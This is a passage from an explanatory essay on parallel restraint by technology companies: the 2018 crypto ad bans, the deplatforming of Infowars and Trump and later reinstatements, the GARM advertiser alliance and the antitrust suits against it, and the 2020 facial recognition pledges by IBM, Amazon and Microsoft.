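Sellers could still advertise on Google for more than four months after Facebook's ban. The former buyer expected them to keep their largest budgets there and move some of the rest to Taboola, which places sponsored links on news sites. Facebook's ban would then have only moved the ads elsewhere. But by May Taboola also refused cryptocurrency ads, according to the trade site PPC Land, and sellers lost their largest source of clicks when Google's ban took effect in June.

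### Accusations of a cartel

In March 2018, cryptocurrency associations from Russia, China and South Korea announced plans to sue Google, Twitter, Facebook and the Russian search company Yandex over what one of the associations' leaders called a "cartel agreement", Asia Times reported. In 2020, Andrew Hamilton, an Australian lawyer based in Israel, brought a class action in Australia alleging that the companies had formed a cartel to block competitors and had cost the cryptocurrency industry hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Information Age.

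No court decided whether Hamilton was right. In September 2023 an Australian federal judge permanently halted his case, partly because no independent solicitor was acting for the people he claimed to represent, according to the law firm Maurice Blackburn. Hamilton then sought leave to appeal.

The public record looks more like parallel decisions than an agreement. The five companies set different dates and barred different things. Twitter exempted exchanges and wallets run by companies listed on a major stock exchange, while Google allowed no such exception. Fortune (2018) pointed out that Twitter's exemption excluded Coinbase, then the largest American exchange, but apparently covered Square, a payments company that sold bitcoin and that Fortune described as Twitter's sister company. A cartel would have had little reason to let one member favour its sister company.

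### Letting licensed sellers back in

Facebook partly reversed its ban on 26 June 2018, 147 days after announcing it. Advertisers could again promote cryptocurrency if the company approved them first. Leathern explained in *Updates to Our Prohibited Financial Products and Services Policy* that applicants had to describe their business, list any licences they held and state whether their stock was publicly traded. Ads for coin offerings and binary options stayed banned.

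Google followed in October by allowing ads from regulated exchanges in the United States and Japan. Each exchange needed Google's certification for the country where its ads would run, according to Google's *Update to Financial products and services policy (October 2018)*.

In 2019 Facebook stopped requiring approval for ads about blockchain news, education and events. Search Engine Journal reported that at about the same time it banned ads for contracts for difference, which let people bet on a price without owning the asset. Facebook was setting its advertising rules separately for each financial product.

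Google and Facebook loosened their rules more widely in 2021. From 3 August, Google accepted ads for American wallets as well as exchanges if the firm had a banking charter or had registered with both FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and at least one state. Google's *Update to Financial products and services policy (June 2021)* also cancelled every existing certificate, so exchanges that had advertised for years had to apply again. Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, went further on 1 December. Blockworks' *Facebook Parent Meta Reverses Crypto Ad Ban* reported that Meta raised the number of licences it accepted from three to 27 and stopped weighing other evidence about applicants. An American firm needed only a FinCEN registration or New York State's cryptocurrency business licence, according to Advertising Law Updates' *Facebook Relaxes Cryptocurrency Advertising Requirements*.

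Both companies still screen these advertisers. Meta's *Cryptocurrency products and services*, as in force in August 2026, requires written permission and a recognised licence, and calls the industry "highly prone to financial scams". Google approves markets one at a time and names the regulator whose licence it accepts in each. Neither company accepts ads for coin offerings.

### A ban replaced and a ban abandoned

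A firm can end a ban by replacing it with a narrower rule or by abandoning it, and the two look alike in a headline. Under a narrower rule, staff still check who customers are and turn some away. A firm abandons a ban when it deletes the rule or stops enforcing it. If the firm replaces the ban, then the ban was a crude, temporary limit that it could impose in a day while it worked out how to tell good customers from bad.

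When Facebook introduced its ban in January 2018, Leathern called the policy "intentionally broad" and promised to revisit it "as our signals improve". Explanations that companies give after the event are weak evidence, but Leathern gave this one five months before the reversal, and it included a promise that outsiders could check.

Google's March notice is better evidence because it combined a ban with conditional approval. Google's *Financial Services* (2018) barred cryptocurrency advertising outright but let firms keep advertising contracts for difference and some kinds of currency trading if a financial regulator had licensed them and Google had certified them. So Google already had a way to admit risky sellers that a regulator had vetted. It extended this to cryptocurrency exchanges six months later, and only in two countries.

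Google allowed cryptocurrency exchanges to advertise in Britain from January 2025 if they had registered with the Financial Conduct Authority, and across the European Union from that April if they held the EU's new licence for cryptocurrency firms. It stopped accepting France's transitional licences on 1 July 2026, the day they expired. PPC Land (2026) concludes from this record that Google's policy on these ads follows financial regulation rather than independent commercial judgement. If this is right, the companies now leave most decisions about who may advertise to governments, and the voluntary part of their restraint is fairly small.

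A sceptical explanation is that the companies wanted the money back and the public had stopped paying attention. Four days after Facebook's reversal, a column in Fortune (2018) mocked its claim to the moral high ground and asked where its conscience had been when it sold political ads to Russians. The timing partly supports this explanation. By June 2018, after the crash, most people had stopped talking about cryptocurrency, which removed the risk of a scandal large enough to make staying out worthwhile. The 2021 loosening came during a new boom, when exchanges had a lot to spend. Meta justified its change by saying that the industry had continued to "mature and stabilize", and eleven months later FTX, one of the largest exchanges, went bankrupt.

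Meta's requirements for advertisers had also become easier to meet. FinCEN registration is meant to help the government trace illicit money, and the bureau warns that registration is not an endorsement of a business. Google also required state registration, so the two companies had noticeably different standards for accepting advertisers.

If the companies had only wanted revenue, they would not have needed to test advertisers before readmitting them, and Google would not have cancelled its existing advertisers' certificates in the middle of a boom. The surviving ban on coin offerings is weaker evidence than it seems, since that market had collapsed and refusing its ads lost the companies little revenue. On balance, the view that the bans were holding measures explains which advertisers came back, and money probably explains why the companies hurried to build a way of readmitting them. TikTok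 took the same crude first step in July 2021, when it banned promotion of all financial products just as Google was about to loosen its rules (FXStreet 2021).

The bans' effect on victims is much less clear. No published count compares losses through these ads before and after 2018, and later figures are discouraging. In June 2022 the Federal Trade Commission said that Americans had reported losing more than $1 billion in cryptocurrency to scams since the start of 2021, and that nearly half of them had first encountered the scam in an ad, post or message on social media. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Meta had internally projected that about a tenth of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods of all kinds. Meta called the estimate rough and overly inclusive.

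These totals cover far more than the ads that the 2018 bans addressed, so they cannot show that the bans failed. They point to a weakness in the rule that replaced the bans. A licence test screens only firms that apply for approval, so catching swindlers who disguise ads as celebrities' investment tips depends on ordinary fraud enforcement. According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only when its systems rated fraud at least 95 per cent certain, and it charged suspected swindlers below that level higher prices.

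## Removing Infowars and Donald Trump, and letting them back

Besides the 2018 bans on deepfakes and cryptocurrency ads, platforms have acted almost in unison against individuals, risking political retaliation more than lost sales. In August 2018 Apple, Facebook, YouTube and Spotify removed most of the output of Infowars, the website and talk-show business of the American conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, within about a day. In January 2021 Twitter, Facebook and YouTube suspended Donald Trump, then still president, within a week of his supporters' attack on the US Capitol. All three had let Trump back by March 2023, and in 2025 they agreed to pay a total of almost $60 million to settle lawsuits that he and others had brought.

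### Infowars, August 2018

Jones had told his audience that the 2012 Sandy Hook school shooting, which killed 20 children and six adults, was a hoax, and some of his followers harassed the bereaved parents for years. In July 2018 the parents of one victim described this in an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, according to Gizmodo Australia. Pressure on the platforms had begun to build on 11 July, according to Digiday (2018), when the CNN reporter Oliver Darcy questioned why Facebook kept Infowars while promising to remove fake news. Some Spotify customers announced they were cancelling their subscriptions.

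The companies took small steps first. In late July YouTube and Facebook removed individual videos, and Facebook blocked Jones from posting for 30 days. Spotify dropped several episodes of his show the following week, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported. Stitcher, a podcast app, removed his podcasts altogether because he and his listeners had harassed people, according to a timeline from Engadget (2018). No large company went that far until Sunday 5 August, when Apple deleted five of the six Infowars podcasts. Facebook took down Jones's four pages early on Monday. Within hours, Spotify followed, as did YouTube, where his main channel had 2.4 million subscribers.

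Each company cited a rule it already had. According to Tobias (2018), in *Why Infowars' Alex Jones was banned from Apple, Facebook, Youtube and Spotify*, most of their explanations concerned hate speech. In *Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2018), Facebook cited posts that glorified violence or dehumanised transgender people, Muslims and immigrants, and stressed that false news had played no part. The public campaign against Jones had been largely about lies, but Facebook's policy on lies was to show them to fewer people, so it needed a different offence to remove him.

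Facebook also had some freedom over when to remove Infowars. It takes a page down after a certain number of strikes, or recorded violations, but keeps that number secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether Infowars reached it that weekend or weeks earlier. Zuckerberg later told the New Yorker that his staff were still debating a new batch of complaints when Apple announced its ban, and that his reaction was "We need to make a decision now" (quoted in Gizmodo Australia).

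Reporting suggests that Facebook, YouTube and Spotify followed Apple's lead in removing Infowars. Paul Joseph Watson, an Infowars editor, called the removals a coordinated purge, but Gruber (2018) quotes the journalist Dylan Byers, whose sources said that Apple's Tim Cook and Eddy Cue decided over the weekend and that the heads of the other three companies acted only after learning of it, without any coordination. People close to these companies had every reason to deny a pact, but Zuckerberg's on-the-record account agrees with theirs and hardly flatters him.

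David Karpf, who studies media and politics at George Washington University, described the removals to Tobias as "herd behavior". Companies that move together share the political attacks that would otherwise fall on one of them, he argued, and no large platform wants to stand out as the one that supports Infowars. In the two-firm example, a firm gained the same from carrying on whatever its rival did, but here each removal made the next one less risky and made it more awkward to keep hosting Infowars. That would explain why the companies hesitated for 25 days after Darcy's question and then acted within a day of Apple.

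Fear of a new law explains little, because the political threat at the time came largely from Republicans in Congress, who were accusing the platforms of suppressing conservatives. Removing Jones was bound to intensify those accusations.

Twitter did not ban Jones at first. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, wrote that Jones had not broken its rules and that the company would not "succumb and simply react to outside pressure" (WHYY, *Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey explains why Alex Jones isn't banned*, 2018). CNN then searched Jones's tweets and found violations, some of which Twitter conceded. On 14 August Twitter suspended him for seven days (Laursen, *Why Twitter Finally Suspended InfoWars' Alex Jones for His Tweets*, 2018). It banned him permanently on 6 September, 32 days after Apple's move, over a video of him shouting at Darcy (Associated Press, *Twitter permanently bans Infowars' Alex Jones,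 citing abusive behavior*, 2018). Apple had led the removals in August, but it may have been following Twitter when it removed the Infowars app from its store the next day, since Cook and Cue had decided in August that the app broke no rule.

### Trump, January 2021

Trump was much harder to remove. He had about 88 million followers on Twitter, and Twitter and Facebook had long made exceptions to their rules for politicians' statements because of their news value. In May 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Trump wrote that "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". Twitter hid the post behind a warning, and Facebook left it alone.

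On 6 January 2021 Donald Trump's supporters broke into the Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his election defeat. The main social networks responded as follows.

| Company | First step | Next step | Ground it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 6 January: 12-hour lock | 8 January: permanent ban | Its election rules, then its rule against glorifying violence |
| Facebook and Instagram | 6 January: 24-hour block | 7 January: block with no end date | Praise for people engaged in violence |
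| YouTube | 12 January: one-week bar on uploads | Late January: bar with no end date | Risk of further violence |

These companies all acted within six days of one another. Smaller services such as Snapchat and Twitch also suspended Trump that week. The timing alone doesn't show whether the companies imitated one another or responded separately to the same events, since Twitter and Facebook both reacted within hours to what everyone was watching on television. Dorsey said a week later that he did not think the companies had coordinated, and that they had more likely reached their own conclusions or taken courage from one another. Their second steps fit the idea that they took courage from one another better than their first steps do. Twitter made its ban permanent a day after Facebook dropped the time limit on its own, and YouTube acted only after both had done so.

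As with Infowars, the written rules left much to the companies' judgment. Twitter based its permanent ban of Trump on two posts from 8 January, in which he praised his voters and said he would not attend his successor's inauguration. Internal messages that Twitter's next owner gave to journalists in 2022 showed that the staff who first reviewed those posts found no incitement. Hundreds of other employees had signed a letter demanding a ban. Executives then considered the posts in the context of the riot and decided that they could encourage more violence.

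The companies also had less to fear from Trump than in 2020. He had two weeks left in office, and the Democrats had won control of the Senate on the day of the attack. A sceptic can reasonably argue that the platforms acted only once he could no longer punish them, though the riot alone might have been enough. Twitter's shares did fall by about 6 per cent on 11 January, the first day of trading after the permanent ban, but more than recovered within a month.

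The restraint extended beyond social networks. Between 8 and 11 January, Google and Apple removed Parler, a lightly moderated network popular with Trump's supporters, from their app stores, and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler went offline for weeks, which gave researchers a rare chance to measure how much of its users' activity moved to other platforms.

### Effects on audience, toxicity and migration

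A ban clearly reduces a person's reach on the platform that imposes it. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Deplatforming as a Moderation Strategy on Twitter*, Jhaver, Boylston and colleagues (2021) used more than 49 million tweets to compare conversation before and after Twitter banned each of three far-right personalities, including Jones. Posts mentioning the three men fell by about 92 per cent on average. Some of that drop is almost automatic, because nobody can reply to an account that no longer exists. Their supporters' behaviour is more informative, and it changed less. They posted somewhat less, and the toxicity of their posts, as scored by software, fell by about 6 per cent.

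Earlier evidence from Reddit showed a larger change among users who stayed. In 2015 Reddit closed several abusive forums, including one that mocked fat people and another devoted to racism. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) used more than 100 million posts and comments to track the members of those two. Many more of them left Reddit than expected. Those who stayed cut their use of hate speech by at least 80 per cent, and the forums they moved to did not become more hateful.

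Twitter also removed about 70,000 accounts in January 2021, many of them connected with the QAnon conspiracy theory. *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) tracked more than 500,000 active users and found that the purge reduced the misinformation shared by the banned users and their followers. Many users who had spread misinformation but had not been banned then left voluntarily. The paper does not estimate the size of the causal effect, because the ban and the riot happened at the same time and the riot might have changed people's behaviour by itself.

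All three studies looked at one site, so they cannot show what users did elsewhere. *Understanding the Effect of Deplatforming on Social Networks* (Ali, Saeed and colleagues, 2021) matched accounts on Gab, a network with few rules, to people whom Twitter or Reddit had suspended. These people became more active and more toxic on Gab than they had been before, but they reached fewer people. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2021) found a similar pattern in two forums that moved from Reddit to their own websites. After the move, both had fewer posts, active users and newcomers. Members of one of them, The_Donald, a forum for Trump supporters, also showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation.

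Parler is the exception to the shrinkage. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media* (2023), by Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, used browsing records from about 113,000 Americans to compare Parler's users with similar people while the site was down. The shutdown raised the chance that a Parler user would visit another fringe network on a given day by 10.9 percentage points on desktop and 15.9 points on phones. Their total activity on fringe sites did not fall, probably because they had already left the mainstream and could switch to a similar fringe network, while Jones and Trump had no close substitute for Facebook or Twitter. Trump started his own network, Truth Social, in 2022, but had fewer than five million followers there when Twitter restored his account that November.

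In terms of the two-firm example, displacement was therefore fairly small when all the large platforms removed the same person. The platforms that stayed open to Jones and Trump gained a few devoted users but very little of the general audience.

### The way back

Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022 and promised to make no major reinstatements until a new moderation council had met. The council never met. On 19 November he restored Trump's account after a poll of Twitter's users in which 51.8 per cent voted in favour.

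Facebook's Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews the company's decisions, upheld Trump's suspension in May 2021 but objected that it had no end date. The company then set the suspension at two years, ending on 7 January 2023. On 25 January Meta, Facebook's parent, announced that the risk to public safety had "sufficiently receded" and that Trump could return, with heavier penalties for new offences. YouTube let him back on 17 March, and said it had weighed the continuing risk of violence against voters' chance to hear from major candidates.

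The platforms readmitted Trump in much the same order as they had removed him, with YouTube last both times, although the removals took six days and the reinstatements took 118. Imitation may explain part of the sequence, since Meta and YouTube could see that Twitter had restored Trump without a disaster. But Meta had set its deadline in 2021, so it would have had to decide in January 2023 whoever owned Twitter.

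Trump had also declared on 15 November 2022 that he was running for president again, four days before Twitter restored him and a week after the election in which Republicans won the House of Representatives. Barring a leading candidate from a major network is a much bigger step than barring a defeated president, and all three reinstatements came after his announcement. The change of owner, the election and the fading risk of violence came almost together. One can say with some confidence that the change of owner mattered most at Twitter, because Musk had wanted the ban lifted before he owned the company. It is harder to say which factor mattered most at the other two companies.

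Musk took longer to restore Jones. In November 2022 he refused, saying Jones had used children's deaths for gain, but in December 2023 he restored him after another poll. The owner and the facts about Jones were the same, but the position of X (Twitter until July 2023) with advertisers had changed. Several of the largest had stopped buying in November 2023, and Musk had publicly insulted them. A company that has already lost its cautious customers has less to lose by offending them, although Musk never gave this as his reason.

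### The settlements of 2025

Trump had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google's YouTube in 2021 over the suspensions, but the law was moving in the companies' favour. A judge dismissed the Twitter case in 2022 and rejected the argument that the company had acted as an arm of the state, The Verge reported. In July 2024 the Supreme Court described a platform's choices about what to show as protected expression.

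Meta, X and YouTube all settled Trump's lawsuits over his account suspensions after he returned to office on 20 January 2025. Meta agreed to pay $25 million that month. X settled in February for about $10 million, and Fernández (2026), who heads its government affairs in the Americas, confirmed to members of Congress that the settlement covered Trump and six other plaintiffs. YouTube agreed in September to pay $24.5 million, of which $22 million went to a trust for the National Mall and the building of a White House ballroom, according to PBS's *YouTube to pay $24.5 million to settle lawsuit over Trump's account suspension* (2025). X's settlement is the most telling because the company had won in court, had already restored Trump's account and had an owner who agreed with him about the ban.

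YouTube's settlement came with a change of policy. On 23 September 2025, six days before the terms became public, lawyers for its parent company, Alphabet, wrote to the House Judiciary Committee, which had subpoenaed the company. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reported that they promised a chance to return to creators banned under YouTube's former rules on Covid-19 and elections. The lawyers also wrote that the Biden administration had pressed the company over users' posts.

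Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed that account in a letter to YouTube's chief executive. Raskin (2025) pointed out that 20 Alphabet employees had given interviews to the committee and that none had described coercion. One confirmed that the rule on vaccine claims dated from October 2020, when Trump was president. Raskin opposes Trump and chose which testimony to quote, but lying to Congress is a crime and the employees had little reason to risk prosecution. Their testimony is a better guide to how YouTube wrote its rules than a letter from lawyers who were settling with the president that same month.

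In practice YouTube let banned creators back only in part. Under the programme it announced that autumn, some creators can apply for a new channel a year after losing the old one, but they do not get their former subscribers back. YouTube considers how severe their violations were and whether their conduct elsewhere could harm its users. Jones and the far-right commentator Nick Fuentes opened new channels in September without waiting for permission, and YouTube removed both within hours, according to *Alex Jones and Nick Fuentes taken off YouTube hours after rejoining* (Marcus, 2025). In August 2026 YouTube still described the programme as a gradual pilot.

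YouTube had therefore dropped its rules on election and pandemic claims but still enforced its 2018 removal of Jones, for which it had cited hate speech and harassment. The restraint that lasted was against a man with few powerful friends and an enormous court judgment against him for defaming the Sandy Hook families.

### GARM and the advertisers

The platforms decided separately and so created no joint body, but their advertisers had formed one. In 2019, companies including Mars, Unilever and Procter & Gamble founded the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) through the World Federation of Advertisers (WFA). GARM wrote common definitions of the content that no advertisement should appear beside, which it called a brand safety floor. Each member could then tell its agency to keep its ads away from that content, and the platforms had one set of standards to meet instead of dozens.

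After Musk bought Twitter, many advertisers left. X later alleged that at least 18 GARM members stopped advertising there in November and December 2022 and that dozens more cut their spending. In July 2024 the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused GARM of organising boycotts of disfavoured media. On 6 August, X sued the WFA and several advertisers under antitrust law. Within two days GARM announced that it was closing because it could not afford to fight the case, according to *The 'ad cartel' Elon Musk accused of collusion is shutting down* (Webster, 2024).

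On 26 March 2026 Judge Jane Boyle dismissed X's suit and barred X from refiling most of its claims. MediaPost's *Judge Tosses Musk's WFA Ad Boycott Suit* sets out her reasoning. Antitrust law protects competition, so X had to show that the alleged boycott harmed competition and not just X. It had not alleged that the advertisers were trying to hand the market to a rival network, or that they had tried to stop anyone else from buying ads on X. Boyle did not need to decide whether the advertisers had agreed to leave, since even an agreement would not have been enough. The same federal court threw out a similar suit by the video site Rumble, according to JURIST's *US federal judge dismisses Trump-tied media company's antitrust lawsuit*.

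The ruling came 19 months after GARM shut down, and it did not settle the wider question. On 15 April 2026, the FTC and eight states sued three of the largest advertising agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, in the same Texas district but on a different theory from X's. Agencies normally compete to offer clients the best tools for keeping ads away from unsuitable material. The FTC argued that the agencies stopped competing on that service when they adopted a shared minimum standard through GARM and an American trade association. It also argued that they deprived some news sites of money by treating "misinformation" as falling below that standard. Under this theory the injured parties include the agencies' own clients, so the government did not face the gap that had defeated X's case.

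The argument never went to trial, because the agencies agreed to settle as the FTC filed its complaint. Omnicom and IPG had accepted a similar order in September 2025 to win approval for their merger, and on 30 June 2026 Havas became the last of the six big agencies to settle. The FTC orders forbid the agencies to agree on common brand safety standards or to restrict advertising on political grounds. A judge's approval makes such an order legally binding but does not establish that the allegations were true.

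An advertiser that dislikes X can still decide on its own to spend its money elsewhere. But in the United States it has become legally dangerous to write the shared standard that lets competitors make that decision together, at least on politically contested subjects. The law firm Proskauer drew lessons from the agencies' case for any trade association that takes up such subjects. The danger also depends on who holds power, since GARM had operated for five years before anyone sued it.

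X appealed against Boyle's ruling, then dropped its claims on 29 July 2026 in a settlement with the WFA. Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute* (2026) reported that the WFA agreed in return not to revive GARM or set up anything like it.

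## Facial recognition for the police, June 2020

The protests over the police killing of George Floyd led IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each to announce, between 8 and 11 June 2020, that they would stop or limit sales of facial recognition software. This software compares a photograph of a face with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches, which police use to identify suspects. Amazon and Microsoft still had such limits in their terms in 2026. But the specialist companies that supplied most American police never joined the three in restricting sales.

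### Two years of groundwork

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of other groups called on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition, its image analysis service, to government agencies. In 2019 they asked Google and Microsoft as well. Google had already said, in December 2018, that it would not offer general-purpose facial recognition until it had worked through the policy questions, so it had nothing to withdraw in 2020. Amazon and Microsoft refused, according to Crockford and Takei, who wrote about the campaign for the ACLU in 2021.

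The ACLU also tested Rekognition, which scores how alike two faces are and lets the customer decide what score counts as a match. In July 2018 the ACLU left that score at its default of 80 per cent and compared photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Nearly two fifths of the 28 were people of colour, who made up only about a fifth of Congress. Amazon disputed the finding and argued that police should use a much higher setting (Fortune, 2020). A higher setting produces fewer false matches, but a police department that never changed the default would have been using the same setting as the ACLU.

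Researchers had found similar faults. In a 2019 study described in TechRadar's *Amazon forbids police from using its facial recognition tech*, Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji found that Rekognition mistook darker-skinned women for men but made almost no errors on light-skinned faces. The study tested how well the software guessed a person's sex rather than matched photographs, so it did not measure how often police would identify the wrong person. That December, a test of photo matching by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, found that many algorithms falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. Amazon had not submitted Rekognition for the test.

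Some Amazon employees and investors objected too. Employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, in June 2018 to ask him to end police sales, and in May 2019 shareholders heavily rejected a proposal to do so. Amazon responded with rules for police customers. It told shareholders in 2022 that it had revised its legal terms in early 2020, before it stopped police use, to require agencies to disclose publicly that they used the software, train their staff, and have a person examine the evidence before acting on a match. In February 2020 Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business, was still defending police use, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

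Amazon had already heard the evidence against the software and chosen to keep selling it under conditions. Facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death, so the death added nothing to that evidence, but it made a company's ties to the police far more embarrassing.

### Three announcements in three days

Floyd died on 25 May. On Monday 8 June IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced his company's withdrawal in a letter to five Democrats in Congress. All five were sponsors of the Justice in Policing Act, introduced that day, according to News India Times' *CEO of IBM Arvind Krishna tells Congress*. On Wednesday Amazon announced its own limit, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called on Microsoft to speak out. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, did so on Thursday in a live interview with The Washington Post, three days after IBM's announcement and 17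 days after the killing.

| Company | What it covered | How long | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | "General purpose" facial recognition and analysis software, for all customers | No end date | None |
| Amazon | Police use of its facial recognition technology | One year | None, but Amazon hoped Congress would act |
| Microsoft | Sales to police departments in the United States | Until the condition is met | A national law "grounded in human rights" |

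IBM's statement is the broadest because it covers a product, not one kind of customer. IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". Crockford and Takei read this as a promise to stop making and selling such systems altogether, but the letter does not go that far. It never defines "general purpose", so a system built for one customer might fall outside the promise. IBM also planned to keep supporting its existing clients, according to an Axios report cited in ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*. The letter also opposes any use of the technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling, but IBM would decide which uses counted.

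Amazon's two-paragraph announcement, *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition*, exempted three organisations that search for trafficking victims and missing children, but did not define "police". Amazon hoped the year "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules". The binding terms, added about two weeks later, were narrower and barred police only from comparing faces in criminal investigations. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced this wording through archived copies of Amazon's terms, where it first appears on 26 June. Amazon says it has never relaxed the moratorium, which is true of the terms but not of the moratorium as announced.

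*Under Pressure, Microsoft Steps Further From Facial Recognition for Police* (Bekker, 2020) quotes an interview in which Smith said that Microsoft was already not selling the technology to American police departments and promised not to start until the country had a suitable law. The promise did not mention federal agencies or foreign police.

Imitation best explains Microsoft's timing. Smith named both IBM and Amazon, and critics were citing their announcements to press Microsoft to make its own. Amazon's timing also suggests imitation, since it acted two days after IBM, but staff and campaigners were pressing it at the same time.

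The threat of regulation worked differently here than it had on the video game companies, which set up age ratings to stop Congress from passing a law. All three technology companies wanted Congress to act. A national law could suit them because cities had begun to ban government use of facial recognition. San Francisco and Cambridge, Massachusetts, had done so by June 2020, and Boston was about to. Rules that allowed police use with safeguards would be much better for a company that hoped to sell the software. Microsoft was already backing a California bill of that sort, which the ACLU believed would expand surveillance (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police*). The pledges may have been sincere, but they also put the companies in a better position to argue about the law.

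### What the pledges cost

IBM's facial recognition business brought in little revenue, and Microsoft gave up no current sales. Microsoft had, however, refused at least one customer before its pledge. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* reports that the company turned down a California police department that wanted to run real-time facial recognition on officers' body cameras and dashboard cameras.

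Amazon had police customers but never said how many. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported at least two, in Florida and Oregon. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the Oregon customer, the Washington County sheriff's office, paid Amazon about $7 a month for its searches. If 1,000 agencies had each paid ten times as much, Amazon would have received $840,000 a year from them, compared with total sales of about $280 billion in 2019. The figure of 1,000 agencies is a guess and probably high.

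These small sums leave out how the market might have grown. Searching live video from thousands of body cameras would use far more computing power than a sheriff's occasional search, and Amazon sells computing power. Amazon therefore gave up almost none of its existing business, but it also gave up a possible future business of unknown size.

### The written limits since 2020

Amazon's one-year moratorium was due to end on 10 June 2021. On 18 May, a week before the first anniversary of Floyd's death, the company extended it indefinitely (ACLU, 2021) and did not explain why. The fixed term meant Amazon had to either renew the pledge or be seen to resume police sales soon after the anniversary, at about the worst time of year to do so.

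The moratorium was still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, after an update in May 2026. The terms allow a "law enforcement agency" to use face comparison in criminal investigations if it follows the rules on training, human review and public disclosure. They bar "police departments" from using it in criminal investigations but let them use it to look for missing persons. The terms define "law enforcement agency" but not "police departments". If the ban covered every law enforcement agency, the rules for criminal investigations would apply to nobody. The natural reading is that some agencies, perhaps including the FBI, are outside the ban.

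In January 2024, the news site FedScoop found Rekognition in the Justice Department's list of its AI systems. The FBI was adapting it, under the name Project Tyr, to search images and videos for nudity, weapons, explosives and "other identifying information". This does not show that the FBI was using it to recognise faces, since many of Rekognition's functions do not involve them. Computer Weekly asked Amazon whether the moratorium covered federal agencies. Amazon replied that nothing in the list showed a violation, but did not answer the question. The FBI declined to comment.

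Amazon also has limited means of enforcing the ban. In November 2026 The Guardian reported that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre in early 2024 for analysis with Rekognition. According to Bureau of AI's *Israeli military reportedly uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon Rekognition*, the leaked documents do not show that the software determined any particular arrest. Saunders (2026), in *Amazon Worker Intifada calls on company to investigate*, reported that a group of Amazon workers petitioned the company to stop such sales. The 2020 pledge never covered foreign armies, so the military's reported use of Rekognition does not break it.

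Amazon's reply is more relevant to the pledge, because AWS said it had no visibility into its customers' workloads. If so, it could not easily tell whether a police department was using Rekognition to search for suspects. The company told shareholders in 2022 that it investigated reports of abuse and had never received a report of the harms critics feared. But a suspect whom police identify with Rekognition may never learn of it, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such harm occurred.

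Microsoft has kept a stricter rule. Its product terms in 2026 still forbid use of its facial recognition services "by or for" an American police department, which also covers police contractors. In 2022, the company began requiring new customers to apply for access and describe their intended use, as it explained in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. It could then turn a police contractor away before supplying anything, whereas Amazon relies largely on customers obeying the terms. In 2024, Microsoft extended its ban to its service for running OpenAI's models, and barred police anywhere in the world from using that service to identify people in real time through mobile cameras.

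IBM returned to the business in part. The Verge reported in 2023 that it had signed a £54.7 million contract with Britain's Home Office for a system that matches fingerprints and, in a later stage, faces for the police and immigration services. IBM replied that the system was not general purpose and could not pick faces out of a crowd on video. Both points are consistent with its 2020 letter, but few people who read that letter in the week of the protests would have expected IBM to be matching faces for the police three years later. IBM had made the most sweeping announcement of the three companies, and it was the only one to take on such a contract openly.

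### The law that never came

The Justice in Policing Act would have restricted federal officers' use of facial recognition and banned its use with body cameras, according to Michigan Public (2020). Those were small parts of a police accountability bill. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2020 and again in March 2021, and Christopher Padilla, who ran IBM's government affairs, wrote to urge Congress to send it to the president. In the Senate, negotiators from the two parties gave up in September 2021 after failing to agree on matters such as police officers' protection from lawsuits. The limits on facial recognition, which had not been the main obstacle, failed with the rest of the bill.

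A bill on facial recognition alone faced a different difficulty, because the people who wanted a law disagreed about its purpose. Civil rights groups wanted to end police use, while the companies wanted rules under which they could sell. Crockford and Takei complained that technology companies were spending millions lobbying Congress for a kind of regulation that community groups did not want. While the two sides blocked each other, police and federal agencies could keep using the software.

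Several Democrats introduced a moratorium bill in June 2020 and reintroduced it on 25 September 2026. It would stop federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems and tie some grants to states passing matching bans (Mills, 2026, *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*). Federal agencies could use such systems only if Congress explicitly authorised them (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*). Since April 2026 the ACLU has sued over two wrongful arrests that followed false matches, one in Maryland and one in Florida.

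The pledges lasted longer because Congress failed to act. Microsoft's promise sounded temporary in 2020, but its condition has never been met, so it has worked as an open-ended ban for more than six years. Amazon had hoped Congress would use the year to act, and the moratorium in its terms no longer has an end date or a link to a law.

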